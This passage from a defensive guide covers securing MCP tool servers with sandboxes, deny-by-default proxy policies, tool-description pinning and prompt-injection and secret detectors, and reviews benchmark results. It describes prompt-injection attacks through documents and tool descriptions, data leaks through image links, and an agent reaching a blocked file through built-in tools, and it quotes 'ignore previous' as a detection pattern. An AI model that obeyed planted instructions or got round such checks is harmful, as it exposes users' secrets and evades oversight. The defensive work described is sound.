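A language model sorted the servers into categories and judged which ones could handle files. The resulting 787 is not a count of vulnerable servers, since it would include a memory server that saves notes to disk as intended. Huang and colleagues call the figure a coarse screening signal and had no independent labels to test it against. The 150 is a count of individual tools, each paired with the policy it was tested under, so it is not a share of the 787 servers.

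A separate scan of source code flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers. Just over a third of its 10,304 findings were for code with no path check. Most of the rest were for checks labelled as possible to bypass, such as a simple text comparison. Servers written for Node.js had more of these faulty checks, and MCP's TypeScript kit, which many of them use, has no built-in helper for confining paths. Faulty checks could well survive longer than missing ones, because a developer who has written a check may feel safer. But a language model produced these findings too, and only the 150 confirmed cases are backed by a working attack.

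### The three-case test

For each candidate, the researchers first needed a boundary. A language model drafted one from the tool's description, its arguments and the way the server starts, and the program widened it where the source code showed that the tool needed other files. They then planted a file with a fake credential outside the boundary and a harmless file inside it, and ran three cases:

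1. The attack runs without a sandbox, and the response has to contain the fake credential.
2. A harmless call runs inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary, and it has to work normally.
3. The attack from the first case runs again inside the same sandbox, and the credential must not appear in the response.

The first run distinguishes a real flaw from code that only looks suspicious. The second checks that the sandbox still allows harmless calls, because a sandbox that blocked everything would stop every attack but be useless. With `git_add`, the first run returned the fake credential, the second staged the harmless file as usual, and the third failed with a permission error from the operating system. The proof was the exact text of the credential in 136 of the 150 cases, and other evidence, such as a file the tool had written, in the remaining 14.

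Huang and colleagues conclude that operating system isolation "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries". Their test can't support "reliably", because it counted only the 150 tools that passed all three cases. If an attack had got through the sandbox, the tool would have failed the third case and been excluded. The study is still useful because it shows that a sandbox can stop 150 working attacks without breaking the one harmless call tested for each tool, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

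The boundaries are a weaker point because nobody checked whether they were right. If the model drew a boundary too tightly, a legitimate read would look like a flaw, and if it drew one too widely, the test would miss a real flaw. There is little doubt about the boundary for Ana's filesystem server, since it's given on the command line. The right boundary is much harder to determine for a tool called `read_build_log` whose developer never said where the logs are.

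The results include few writes outside the allowed directory. The main test checks responses for stolen text, so it can miss a tool that overwrites a file outside its folder and returns "done". The researchers followed up one such case in a server called `mcp-architect`, which built a file path from a project ID in the call. A crafted ID made the server write outside its storage folder. It is unknown how common such writes are, but a single write to a settings file can do a lot of harm.

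The sample is skewed. About a third of the catalogue reached the start-up stage, and of the servers that started successfully, 97% used Node.js or Python and 84% came from one registry. The researchers reported 13 findings to developers. Two of them, in the Git server's `git_add` and `git_init` tools, have CVE numbers and fixes. Cyata's Yarden Porat had reported the `git_init` flaw first. The other 11 findings were still pending when the study was written.

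### What a proxy can check in the arguments

In 144 of the 150 confirmed cases, the attack passed a plain path as an argument. Because the path is in the message, a proxy can resolve it and compare it with the allowed directory, folder by folder, before the message reaches the server.

To catch these calls, the proxy has to interpret each path exactly as the server will. In the 2025 code that Beber published, the filesystem server expanded `~` to the user's home folder and read relative paths from the folder in which the server had started. A proxy that treated `~` as an ordinary folder name would check the wrong location. Git's `files` argument is relative to `repo_path`, so the proxy has to join the two before checking the result. Someone also has to configure the proxy to check project IDs, because they can end up in a path even though nothing in the name suggests it. It's safest for the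 proxy to refuse any form of path that it can't reliably interpret.

| Attempt | Can the proxy stop it? |
|---|---|
| A read in `work-private` | Yes, by comparing folder names |
| A path that leaves `work` through `..` | Yes, after resolving it |
| `git_add` with a file outside the repository | Yes, if it joins `files` to `repo_path` |
| A path through a symbolic link | Only if it sees the same disk as the server |
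| A document that refers to a file elsewhere | Not without reading that document format |
| A file that changes after the check | No |

Ana's proxy runs on the same laptop as the server, so it can resolve symbolic links itself. If she moves the server into a Docker container, the same link may lead to one place inside the container and a different place, or nowhere, outside it. If the server runs on another machine, the proxy can't resolve its links at all.

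Six of the 150 cases needed a structured document. Some tools open a Word file, a 3D model or a configuration file and then load other files that it mentions. The attacker puts the path inside the document, so the call may contain only the document's own, permitted location. To catch this, the proxy would need to parse each format and follow references by the same rules as the tool. All six were among the 38 cases that got past a check in the tool's source code, so documents may matter more against servers that check their arguments.

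A proxy can't fix the race between checking a path and using it. The gap between the two is longer for the proxy's check than for the server's, because the server still has to parse the message and open the file after the proxy has looked at the disk.

Checking paths in the proxy is worthwhile even when the server already checks them. For the three months between Beber's report and the patch, a proxy with a correct folder comparison would have protected `work-private` from the prefix flaw. This works only if the proxy's developer avoids the same mistake, which is common. Huang and colleagues point to security advisories for Claude Code, whose path checks had both a prefix flaw and a link flaw. A defender can test for the prefix flaw by asking the proxy for a file in a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the allowed folder's name.

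### A sandbox around the server

Ana can sandbox her filesystem server with Landlock on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. A container can do much the same by giving the server only the folders she chooses. She would let the server read and write in `/home/ana/work`, let it read its own program and the libraries it needs, and block everything else, including network access.

The operating system applies these limits when the server tries to open a file, based on the file's actual location, regardless of the text in the call or the result of the server's own check. The unpatched server would approve a read in `work-private`, try to open the file and get a permission error. A read through a symbolic link to `.ssh` would fail the same way, because the system follows the link and applies the rule to the target. The limits also cover a path that a tool finds inside a Word document, because the library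 that opens the file runs in the same process. If an attacker swaps a file for a link after the server's check, the system still refuses to open a target outside the allowed directory.

This covers nearly everything in the lower half of the table, as well as flaws that nobody has found yet. Ana only needs to know which folders the server has to use, which is easier to work out than which arguments hold paths.

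The proxy already starts the filesystem server, so one more change to the settings can make it do so through the sandbox program. The proxy should stay outside the sandbox so that the server can't reach its log or policy. Every server needs its own limits. If Ana restricts the filesystem server but leaves the Git server with her full permissions, a flaw like the one in `git_add` still exposes her keys.

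Sandboxes fail most easily when their settings allow too much. Many developers install Node.js in their home folder, and a server that runs on it must be able to read it there. If Ana lets the server read all of `/home/ana`, it can read `.ssh` and `work-private` again. She should allow only the folder that contains Node.js. She can then run the same test the researchers used by planting a fake credential outside the limits, asking for it through the server, and checking that an ordinary task still works. The response should not contain the credential, but she may not see an error, because some tools return an empty answer when the system blocks a read. The blocked call can therefore look successful in the proxy's log.

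A hard link can also get around the directory limits. It gives a file outside `work` a second name inside it, and the system then treats the file as being there. Unlike a symbolic link, a hard link has no target to resolve, so neither the server nor a typical sandbox will detect it. Somebody has to create the hard link first, and the filesystem server has no tool for that either.

The sandbox would have reduced the harm from Cyata's code execution attack without preventing it. A program that Git starts inherits the Git server's limits, so it couldn't have read Ana's keys or contacted the internet. It could still have changed the source code in `project`, which Ana later runs with her own permissions. The limits also don't apply to the host's built-in shell, because the host starts that shell itself.

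Huang and colleagues suggest adding a field to MCP's tool list for the files each tool needs to read and write. The host could show this list to the user for approval and then enforce it through the operating system. A dishonest developer could still ask for too much access, but the request would be visible, and unlike today's read-only hint, it would restrict the running server. Until something like this exists, Ana has to write the limits herself.

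Even well-written directory limits let the agent access `project/.env` and `.vscode/mcp.json`, because both are in the folder it needs for its job. The proxy needs rules to protect them.

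## Writing rules for tools and paths

A fixed rule checks a call's tool name, its arguments and the state of the disk. It uses no model, so the same call with the same disk state always gets the same result, however persuasive the planted text was. The check is also fast. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) reports a median of 5.7 microseconds per call.

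The drawbacks are that somebody has to write the rules and nearly every rule also stops some harmless calls. The steps below are in the order Ana would take them, from connecting the proxy to deciding what happens when it breaks.

### Route every server through the proxy

The settings entries for both of Ana's servers have to start the proxy. She can run a separate proxy for each server or one gateway in front of both. Separate proxies are simpler, and if one crashes, the other server keeps working. But rules that depend on earlier calls to another server need a shared gateway, or at least a shared record of calls.

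One open-source wrapper of the simpler kind is mcp-context-protector, which the security firm Trail of Bits introduced in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a short blog comment that reuses the announcement's title, raises two objections. One is that developers must configure servers through the wrapper, while hosts increasingly offer stores where people add servers directly. This is a problem for Ana, because a server she adds from a store won't go through her proxy. She could run a short script at login that warns her if any `command` in the settings starts something other than the proxy.

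Chaining gateways seems feasible for local servers, because the wrapper is an ordinary MCP server and works with any server behind it, including another wrapper. The other objection, that a team can have only one gateway and will choose it for monitoring or caching rather than security, therefore seems overstated in that case.

### Show the model only the tools it needs

To summarise the inbox, the agent needs three of Ana's 15 tools: `list_directory`, `read_text_file` and `write_file`. The proxy can delete the other 12 from the tool lists. Ana could instead tell the model in its prompt which tools to use. This requires no extra software.

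*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two approaches using 507 tools for payments, messaging, analytics and other business services. Each tool has a tag for its area, and an agent's role determines which areas it may use. The proxy checks the role when the host requests the tool list, and leaves out tools from areas the role may not use. It checks again when a call arrives, because a planted instruction can name a tool that isn't on the list.

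The 200 test tasks tempt the model to pick a forbidden tool. In one, somebody tells an analytics agent that he is the chief financial officer and demands an urgent refund, which only a payments tool can issue. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | All tools, no instructions | All tools, prompt lists the permitted ones | Proxy removes forbidden tools |
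|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list. The middle column probably makes prompts look worse than they are, because the test forced the model to choose a tool every time. In a second experiment, the models could decline. With only the prompt restricting it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools couldn't fulfil. The other two models, Llama and Qwen, declined in only 13% and 35% of cases.

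All three models are small, and the tempting requests came as tasks for the agent rather than as text in a file, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen with Ana's inbox. Still, removing a tool from the list is more reliable than prompting a model not to use it, even if the model nearly always follows the prompt.

A shorter tool list can change how well a model does permitted tasks. With the proxy instead of the prompt, Llama's success rate on harmless tasks rose from 77.9% to 82.1%, but Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls, so Qwen must have made worse choices from the shorter list.

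Uppala puts the delay at less than 2 milliseconds per request. That is true of the median tool-list request, at 1.5 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took at least 4.4 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from a database lookup, which a laptop with two servers doesn't need. Both figures are small compared with the half a second or more that a model typically takes to respond.

### Full lists or tools on demand

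Choosing tools by hand becomes tedious when there are hundreds of them. Some gateways instead let the model search for tools as it needs them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, compared seven gateways, four that give the model the full list and three that work on demand. Of the benchmark's 524 tasks, 150 contain an indirect attack. These are the averages before the team added any unrelated tools:

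| Agent program and model | Indirect attack success, full list | Indirect attack success, on demand | Harmless tasks completed, full list | Harmless tasks completed, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 30.9% | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 | 42.5% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 71.8% |

With GPT-5.4, on-demand gateways reduced attack success by about a third and hardly reduced the number of completed tasks. The larger reduction in the second row is misleading because GPT-5.1 often skipped the search and called tools that didn't exist, so it failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

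Almost all of the GPT-5.4 gap came from the 102 attacks planted in tools. These succeeded 45% to 54% of the time with full-list gateways, depending on how many unrelated tools the team added, and about 31% of the time with on-demand gateways. In the other 48 attacks, the agent came across the hostile text in its environment while working, and the success rates for the two types of gateway were within about 3 percentage points of each other.

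The protection may come from shorter tool descriptions rather than from searching for tools on demand. Bifrost and Enkrypt both work on demand, but Bifrost let through about 20% of tool attacks, the lowest rate among on-demand gateways, while Enkrypt let through 41%. Bifrost shortens tool descriptions, so the planted instruction often never reaches the model. A proxy that shows the model the full tool list might get some of the same protection by cutting every description to its first two sentences, though nobody in the study tried this.

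The security tests cover customer relations, finance and travel, not filesystems, and the team ran each test only once. A hostile document in Ana's inbox is an attack through the environment, and on-demand tool discovery made no difference against attacks of that kind. With 15 tools, she is better off choosing three herself. On-demand discovery makes more sense for a company with a huge catalogue. With 1,500 unrelated tools and GPT-5.4, gateways that listed every tool used an average of 233,300 tokens per turn, while those with on-demand discovery used 12,600.

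### Pin each tool description

Pinning protects against a tool whose description is changed to a malicious one after Ana has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that current clients don't alert the user to such a change. The proxy therefore has to alert her.

Trail of Bits' wrapper works like this:

1. When Ana adds a server, the wrapper blocks all its tools and keeps their descriptions from the host.
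2. Ana reviews the server's instructions and the descriptions of its tools and parameters on the command line. The wrapper makes hidden terminal control characters visible, because they can conceal text.
3. When she approves the server, the wrapper saves this configuration in a local database.
4. If a tool later appears or changes, the wrapper withholds that tool until she approves it. The unchanged tools keep working.
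5. If the server's general instructions change, the wrapper blocks the whole server.

Trail of Bits warns that people who see too many of these reviews will stop reading them, and suggests that organisations whose servers change often have security engineers do the reviewing. It is uncertain how often Ana would have to review something. The closest measurement is in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which followed the official MCP registry for 89 days. In 30 days, 3.3% of servers changed their description, and 11.9% changed something in their entry. But these descriptions are summaries of a whole server, in at most 100 characters. The tool descriptions that the model reads are longer and could change more often.

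Proxies usually compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text, and small inconsistencies in computing them cause false alarms. In Bharti's scanner, one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing and another didn't, so 34 of 781 entries wrongly appeared out of date. The same code should compute both hashes, and they should cover the tool's name, description, argument schema and hints.

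Ana could also keep each server at a fixed version and never update automatically. This keeps both the code and the description unchanged. Pinning the description alone isn't enough, because a developer can add a backdoor without changing the description. However, she then has to install security updates herself, and an old filesystem server would still have the 2025 path flaws. A proposed MCP extension called ETDI has developers sign their tool definitions, but Ana can't use it unless both host and server developers adopt it. For two servers, fixed versions with pinned descriptions are manageable.

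### Deny by default

Ana can list the calls she forbids and allow the rest, or list the calls she permits and refuse the rest. A list of forbidden calls interrupts her less, but it allows any call she didn't think to forbid. If an update adds `copy_file`, the agent can use it immediately. With a list of permitted calls, the new tool stays unavailable until she adds it to the list.

General rules can miss many dangerous tool calls. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) built a gateway into an operating system and tested it on 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous. With the gateway's language model switched off, the remaining rules, which included a text filter for known attack phrases, trust levels for agents and 12 general principles, caught only 10 of the 37. The published accuracy score implies that these rules also refused 9 of the 64 harmless calls.

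Son concludes that hand-written rules aren't enough without a model to interpret the call. The result supports a weaker claim, because the rules were mostly general descriptions of harm and Son alone wrote and labelled the test calls. A rule that permits reads only in `inbox` can block a read of a private key without describing harm, but somebody has to specify the permitted folder for each job.

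The proxy needs a fixed order for applying conflicting rules. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then rules that require the user's approval, then allow rules, according to a University of Vermont guide. Ana should use the same order, because if the most recent rule took precedence, a broad permission she added in a hurry could override the rule that protects `.env`.

### Rules per user or per task

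Rules written for a user have to permit everything Ana's agent might need during the week, including source code edits and mail. Rules written for a single task can be much tighter, but somebody has to write a set for each task. Shavit had a model, GPT-5.2, write them. Before the agent reads anything, the model receives the user's request and the tool catalogue and lists the tools the task should need, with limits on their arguments where the request determines them. Ordinary code then checks each call against this plan. A hostile document can't add a tool to the plan because the model finishes it before the agent opens the document.

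Shavit applied such plans to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. The table counts an attack as successful if the agent originally followed it and the rules would have let its first harmful write or outgoing call through:

| Rules | Attack success | Harmless tasks with at least one call stopped or held for review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
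| Permitted tools | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools, lookups of the user's own data exempt | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Permitted tools and argument limits | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| Permitted tools and argument limits, lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% |
| Permitted tools, argument limits and order of steps | 2.0% | 40.4% |

The simple tool list provides most of the protection. Shavit prefers the setup in the fifth row and says it blocks 8.8% of harmless tasks, but that figure leaves out calls it only flags for review. A proxy without a reviewer would have to refuse those calls too to achieve the 4.3%, and would then interfere with a quarter of harmless tasks.

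The exemption for lookups works well in AgentDojo because the harm there nearly always comes from a later write or message. It would be a mistake on Ana's laptop, where reading `.env` is enough to send the password to the company that runs the model. She can exempt reads in `inbox` from further checks, but not all reads.

The recorded agent used GPT-4o, from May 2024. When Shavit tried 20 attacked runs with GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of the attacks, so these rates don't carry over to current models. The estimate of harmless tasks lost may also be too high, because a recording can't show whether the agent would have found another permitted way to finish. In live runs of AgentDojo's own tool filter, where a model picks the tools beforehand, attack success fell to 6.5% and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

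Most of Ana's work with the agent falls into a few types, so she doesn't need a model to write her rules. She could keep one profile each for summaries, coding and mail, and pick one when she starts. The summary profile should be the default because it permits the least.

### Separate the folders for reading and writing

If Ana lets the agent both read and write in `inbox`, it can alter the documents it is supposed to summarise. The strictest solution is to run the filesystem server in read-only mode. The agent then gives the summary in its answer, and Ana pastes it into `notes.md` herself. This is the best choice for one short summary, because nothing the agent does through the server can damage a file.

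If Ana wants a summary of every document each week, pasting them gets tiresome. She could create a `work/summaries` folder and permit writes only there. The proxy can also block overwrites in that folder, so a bad summary can't replace a good one. This limits the damage the agent can do but doesn't eliminate it, because Ana or another program will later read what the agent wrote.

Limits built into the server are preferable where they exist, because they also apply to calls that bypass the proxy. The proxy is useful for distinctions the server doesn't make, such as allowing an agent to create files but not replace them. It should treat both paths in a `move_file` call as writes, because the call removes the file from one path and creates it at the other.

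### List the protected paths

Ana needs two lists. One covers files that the agent may not read or change, such as `.env`, private keys and everything in `.vscode` and `.git`. The other covers files that it may read but not change, such as `AGENTS.md`, `package.json` and other files that contain instructions for a model or start a program.

A rule can list exact paths or name patterns. An exact path like `work/project/.env` never blocks the wrong file, but it misses the `.env` in a second project. The pattern `.env*` covers both files and `.env.backup`, but it also blocks `.env.example`, a template without real passwords that developers share on purpose and that a coding agent may need. Patterns are still the better default, since blocking a template does less harm than leaking a password. On Windows and most Macs, the comparison has to ignore case, because `agents.md` and `AGENTS.md` are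 the same file there.

Path protection works only if the proxy checks the canonical path and refuses to move a folder that contains a protected file. The policy and the proxy's log should be outside `/home/ana/work` so that no file tool can reach them.

### Cap size and rate

A cap limits how much an agent can do before somebody notices. Some servers have their own caps. For example, the Rust filesystem server documented in docs.rs' *fs-mcp-rs 1.2.4* has settings for the maximum size of written files and the maximum number of simultaneous requests.

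Son's gateway limits rates by giving each tool an allowance that refills steadily. Each call uses part of it, and calls fail while it is empty. One example allows ten web requests per second. A rate limit suits a busy server but does little against a slow mistake, because an agent limited to one write per second can still write 3,600 files in an hour. For a task with a clear end, a cap on total calls is better. Ana's inbox summary takes eight calls, so a cap of 60 reads and five writes leaves plenty of room.

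The proxy should limit reads by counting files instead of calls, because one `read_multiple_files` call can contain hundreds of paths. No limit will prevent an attacker from stealing a password, because that takes only one read.

### Refuse when the proxy fails

If the proxy can't check a call, it can let the call through or refuse it. Letting it through allows Ana to keep working, but then anything that crashes the check also disables the policy. Son's gateway refuses every call while its model is unavailable. If Ana's entire local proxy crashes, no calls get through, because the crash also breaks the connection to the server.

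The greater danger is a rule that fails quietly while the proxy keeps running. In Shavit's early runs, the program couldn't parse about a quarter of the argument limits the model wrote, and silently dropped them. The later version parsed all 340. A proxy should not start if it can't read one of its rules, since Ana would otherwise believe the rule was active.

She also needs the proxy to log tool calls, because MCP doesn't require anyone to record them, as *ChainWatch* (2026) points out. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a log that records every decision, with each record containing a hash of the one before. If someone changes an old record, the later hashes no longer match. For a single laptop, an ordinary file that the agent can't write to is probably enough.

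### Ten calls through one policy

Ana uses the summary profile and asks for the summary in a new file in `summaries`. The policy might look like this, in an invented format:

```yaml
profile: summarise-inbox
default: refuse
tools:
  files: [list_directory, read_text_file, write_file]
  mail: []
read: [/home/ana/work/inbox]
write: [/home/ana/work/summaries]
overwrite: false
protected:
  no_access: [".env*", "*.pem", "id_*", ".vscode/", ".git/"]
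  no_write: [AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, SKILL.md, package.json, Makefile]
limits:
  write_bytes: 200000
  reads_per_task: 60
  writes_per_task: 5
on_error: refuse
```

| Call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_text_file` on `inbox/quote-118.txt` | Allow | Permitted tool and read folder |
| `read_text_file` on `project/.env` | Refuse | Protected path |
| `read_text_file` on `project/parts.md`, a parts list that a quote refers to | Refuse | Outside the read folder, although **the call is harmless** |
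| `write_file` to `summaries/inbox.md`, a new 4 KB summary | Allow | Permitted tool, write folder and size |
| `write_file` to `summaries/AGENTS.md` | Refuse | Protected name, although the folder is permitted |
| `write_file` to `summaries/log.txt`, 300 KB of repeated text | Refuse | Over the size limit |
| `write_file` to `.vscode/mcp.json` | Refuse | Protected path |
| `move_file` from `inbox/terms.txt` to `project/AGENTS.md` | Refuse | Tool not permitted |
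| `send_mail` to an outside address | Refuse | No mail tools in this profile |
| `write_file` to `summaries/offers.md`, with a remote image link that contains a supplier's prices | Allow | Every rule permits it, although **the call is harmful** |

The last call leaks the prices once a program loads the image. Its tool, folder, name and size are all valid, so only checking the text could catch it.

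Three of the refused calls break more than one rule. The read of `.env` and the write to `.vscode/mcp.json` both target protected paths outside the permitted folders. The move to `project/AGENTS.md` would break the folder and protected-name rules even if the profile permitted `move_file`. The protected paths become important once Ana starts to widen the folders, though they seem redundant in these three cases.

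### How a policy goes wrong

She will be tempted to widen them so the agent can read the parts list. The quickest fix is to add `project` to the read folders, but that gives the agent access to all her source code when it needs only one file. The next week she adds another exception for a colleague's template, and after a few months of exceptions, each reasonable at the time, the profile permits all of `work`. Copying `parts.md` into `inbox` would have solved the first problem without changing the policy.

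Ana can easily detect the drift by running the ten calls again after every change. If a call that used to be refused is now allowed, the new exception is too broad. The log also lists which exceptions the agent has used, so she can delete any that have gone unused for a month. Giving each exception a reason and an expiry date helps, because people forget after a few months why the agent needed a folder.

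The agent can also reach the file by another route, even when the policy is strict. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code can read and search files in the working directory with its built-in tools, and run a set of read-only shell commands, without asking for approval. If the proxy refuses a read of `.env`, the model may try one of these instead, even with no attacker involved. Ana can add the same refusals to the host's permission rules, but the shell needs a sandbox because, as the Vermont guide warns, a control on the built-in file tools doesn't automatically cover it.

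Even a gateway inside the operating system can miss paths. Son first claimed to check all 123 paths from the agent to the system, then withdrew the claim after a new count. That count lists 59 paths, six of which reach storage, the network or other agents without a check.

On Ana's laptop, a missed route shows up as a mismatch between the log and the disk. If a file changed during the task and the log has no write for it, something else made the change. Reads are harder to trace because they leave the file unchanged. To test for them, she can put an invented password in a fake `.env` and ask the agent for the password. If the answer is correct and the log contains only a refusal, the agent read the file some other way, most likely with the host's built-in tools.

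## Scanning calls and results for injected instructions and secrets

Ana's policy let one harmful call through, a `write_file` to `summaries/offers.md` with a supplier's prices in the address of a remote image. An inbox summary doesn't need images from the web, so the proxy can block this call by refusing to write any Markdown file that links to one. Planted instructions are harder to find than image links because they are ordinary sentences, and any detector for them will miss some attacks and flag some harmless text.

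### Patterns, classifiers and judges

A proxy can look for fixed patterns, such as the words "ignore previous" or the name of a sensitive file. It can also run a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to score each text, and flag any text that scores above a threshold. A similar method, embedding comparison, uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and the proxy measures how close these are to the numbers for stored examples of attacks. The proxy can also use a second language model as a judge to classify the text as safe or unsafe.

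Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, built a proxy with all three and tested them on the same texts. Their published precision and recall imply the false-positive rates below:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 38.9% | 0.6% | 2 ms |
| Trained classifier | 93.5% | 2.3% | 55 ms |
| Judge: GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 5.8% | 788 ms |
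| Judge: Llama 3 8B | 41.0% | 0.6% | 168 ms |
| Judge: Gemma 7B | 90.7% | 95.5% | 414 ms |
| All three combined, GPT-4o mini as judge | 99.5% | 6.4% | 506 ms |

For Ana's eight-call summary, the classifier would add less than half a second and GPT-4o mini about six seconds. The eight judges in the test caught 70% of attacks on average, with a range from 14% to 97%. Gemma caught most attacks only because it flagged nearly everything.

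The classifier's result is inflated because it was trained on examples from the same collection as the test. Before that training, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 59% for a program that called every text harmless. The harmless texts were also tool descriptions, not documents like those in Ana's inbox.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how much the training text matters. He tested fifteen detectors and two judges on tool results from two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions. The first three columns show the attacks caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless texts, and the last shows false positives at the detector's default threshold:

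| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| Judge: Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, which explains its score there. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and it did best on both agent benchmarks. But Ana's filesystem server returns the plain text of letters, tables and code, which looks more like BIPIA than like the agent benchmarks, and Horizon-Labs missed most of the attacks in BIPIA. Liu gave the judges the user's request, an advantage that Ana's proxy doesn't have.

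### Where to look for instructions and for secrets

The proxy should scan results for instructions, because results bring outside text to the model. That text includes file names in a directory listing, error messages and anything the host fetches as a resource. The proxy needs to scan tool descriptions only when Ana approves them, since pinning detects later changes.

The proxy should scan arguments for secrets, because arguments carry data out. The most important ones to scan are the body of a `send_mail` call and the text of a `write_file` call into a shared folder. It is also useful to scan `write_file` text for instructions, which can stop the agent from saving a planted sentence in `notes.md`, where the sentence would affect later tasks. Similarly, the proxy can scan results for secrets and remove a password that Ana pasted into her notes before sending the text to the company that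 runs the model.

Secret scanners generally combine a few methods. One scanner, part of a defence called CASCADE, looks for words such as "password" and "token", the formats of five kinds of access key, and long strings that look random. Some keys are easy to recognise by format, such as a type of Amazon key that always begins with AKIA.

The test for randomness uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a string spreads over different characters:

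H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character i. CASCADE's scanner flags long strings that score above 4.5. A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, so it needs at least 23 characters to exceed 4.5. If Ana's database password has 12 characters, it can score at most 3.58, so this test will never find it. The test will also flag harmless checksums, and JavaScript projects store hundreds of these in their lock files.

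Ana can better protect secrets she already knows about by having the proxy read the values in `project/.env` when it starts and refuse any call that contains one of them. Exact matching finds short passwords and rarely causes false alarms. It doesn't protect a supplier's prices, which have no special format and appear legitimately in Ana's own summary.

### An audit of 5,000 decisions

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) is an unusually candid account of how CASCADE behaves, written by its developers. It reviews their test results record by record and corrects earlier versions of the paper, the first of which presented the results of the rules alone as those of the whole system.

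CASCADE runs entirely on the user's machine. It applies a set of rules, compares the text with 565 stored examples, and combines the results into a decision to allow the text, deny it or refer it to a person. It can also have a local copy of Llama 3 review some of the referred texts. The test set contained 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts:

| | Rules alone | CASCADE without Llama 3 | CASCADE with Llama 3 |
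|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks denied | 61.05% | 0.80% | 42.28% |
| Attacks denied or referred | 61.05% | 94.77% | 94.77% |
| Harmless texts denied | 6.05% | 1.51% | 4.73% |
| Harmless texts denied or referred | 6.05% | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| All texts referred to a person | 0% | 68.5% | 38.6% |
| Average time per text | 0.9 ms | 12 ms | 834 ms |

Without Llama 3, CASCADE has a false-positive rate of 11.70% if a referral counts as an alarm and 1.51% if it doesn't. The 94.77% detection rate counts referrals as alarms, so it shouldn't be paired with the 1.51%. When referrals don't count, CASCADE stopped 0.80% of attacks and left 68.5% of all texts for somebody to read.

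Ana would have to read less than 68.5% of her traffic, because attacks made up 70% of the test set and most of the referrals. CASCADE referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts, or about 10%. At that rate, she would still get close to one question for every eight-call summary.

The secret scanner caused all 23 wrong denials, so the 1.51% isn't the instruction detector's error rate either. The scanner was designed for output but ran on the first 100 characters of each input. One of the denied texts was a question about how to reset a forgotten password. Ana's proxy would make the same mistake if it blocked every outgoing email containing the word "password", so a keyword match should at most trigger a request for confirmation.

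The test set also made CASCADE look better. About two thirds of its texts consisted of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, short passages that imitate tool traffic. All four wrappers used for attacks contained a suspicious phrase, and the one used for harmless texts didn't. A rule that read only the wrapper would have caught 72.84% of all attacks with no false alarms, which beats the 93 patterns tested alone.

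The set also included the original texts, so the researchers could measure the effect of the wrappers. CASCADE flagged 21.15% of harmless texts on their own but only 3.21% of the same texts in a wrapper. It flagged 86.00% of attacks without a wrapper and 97.99% with one. On distinct texts without wrappers, it flagged 85.84% of attacks and 21.13% of harmless texts. These last two figures are the most relevant to Ana's documents, but they are probably still optimistic because the developers had tuned the system on the same test set.

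Decisions also depended on when a text arrived. CASCADE used different thresholds during a warm-up period. It denied twelve attacks near the start but only referred identical copies that came later. If Ana's scanner adjusts its own thresholds, its log should record the threshold used for each decision. Otherwise she can't explain why the scanner stopped a file on Monday and allowed it on Thursday.

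Llama 3 reviewed 1,628 texts in 68 minutes, or about 2.5 seconds per text. It changed 1,492 referrals to denials, and 1,443 of those texts were attacks. This considerably shortened the queue for human review but tripled the share of harmless texts denied. The review couldn't clear false alarms because CASCADE's policy kept texts in the queue even when Llama 3 classified them as harmless. Clearing those texts would have let through 57 harmless ones and 33 attacks. Llama 3 also gave inconsistent classifications within 23 of 360 groups of identical texts.

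### What other MCP defences report

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compare CASCADE with six other defences, including MCP-Guard. Four more of them are relevant here, and each uses a different method:

- *MCP Guardian* (2025) describes a proxy with patterns, rate limits and a log.
- *MCPShield* (2026) uses a language model to probe a server and decide whether to trust it.
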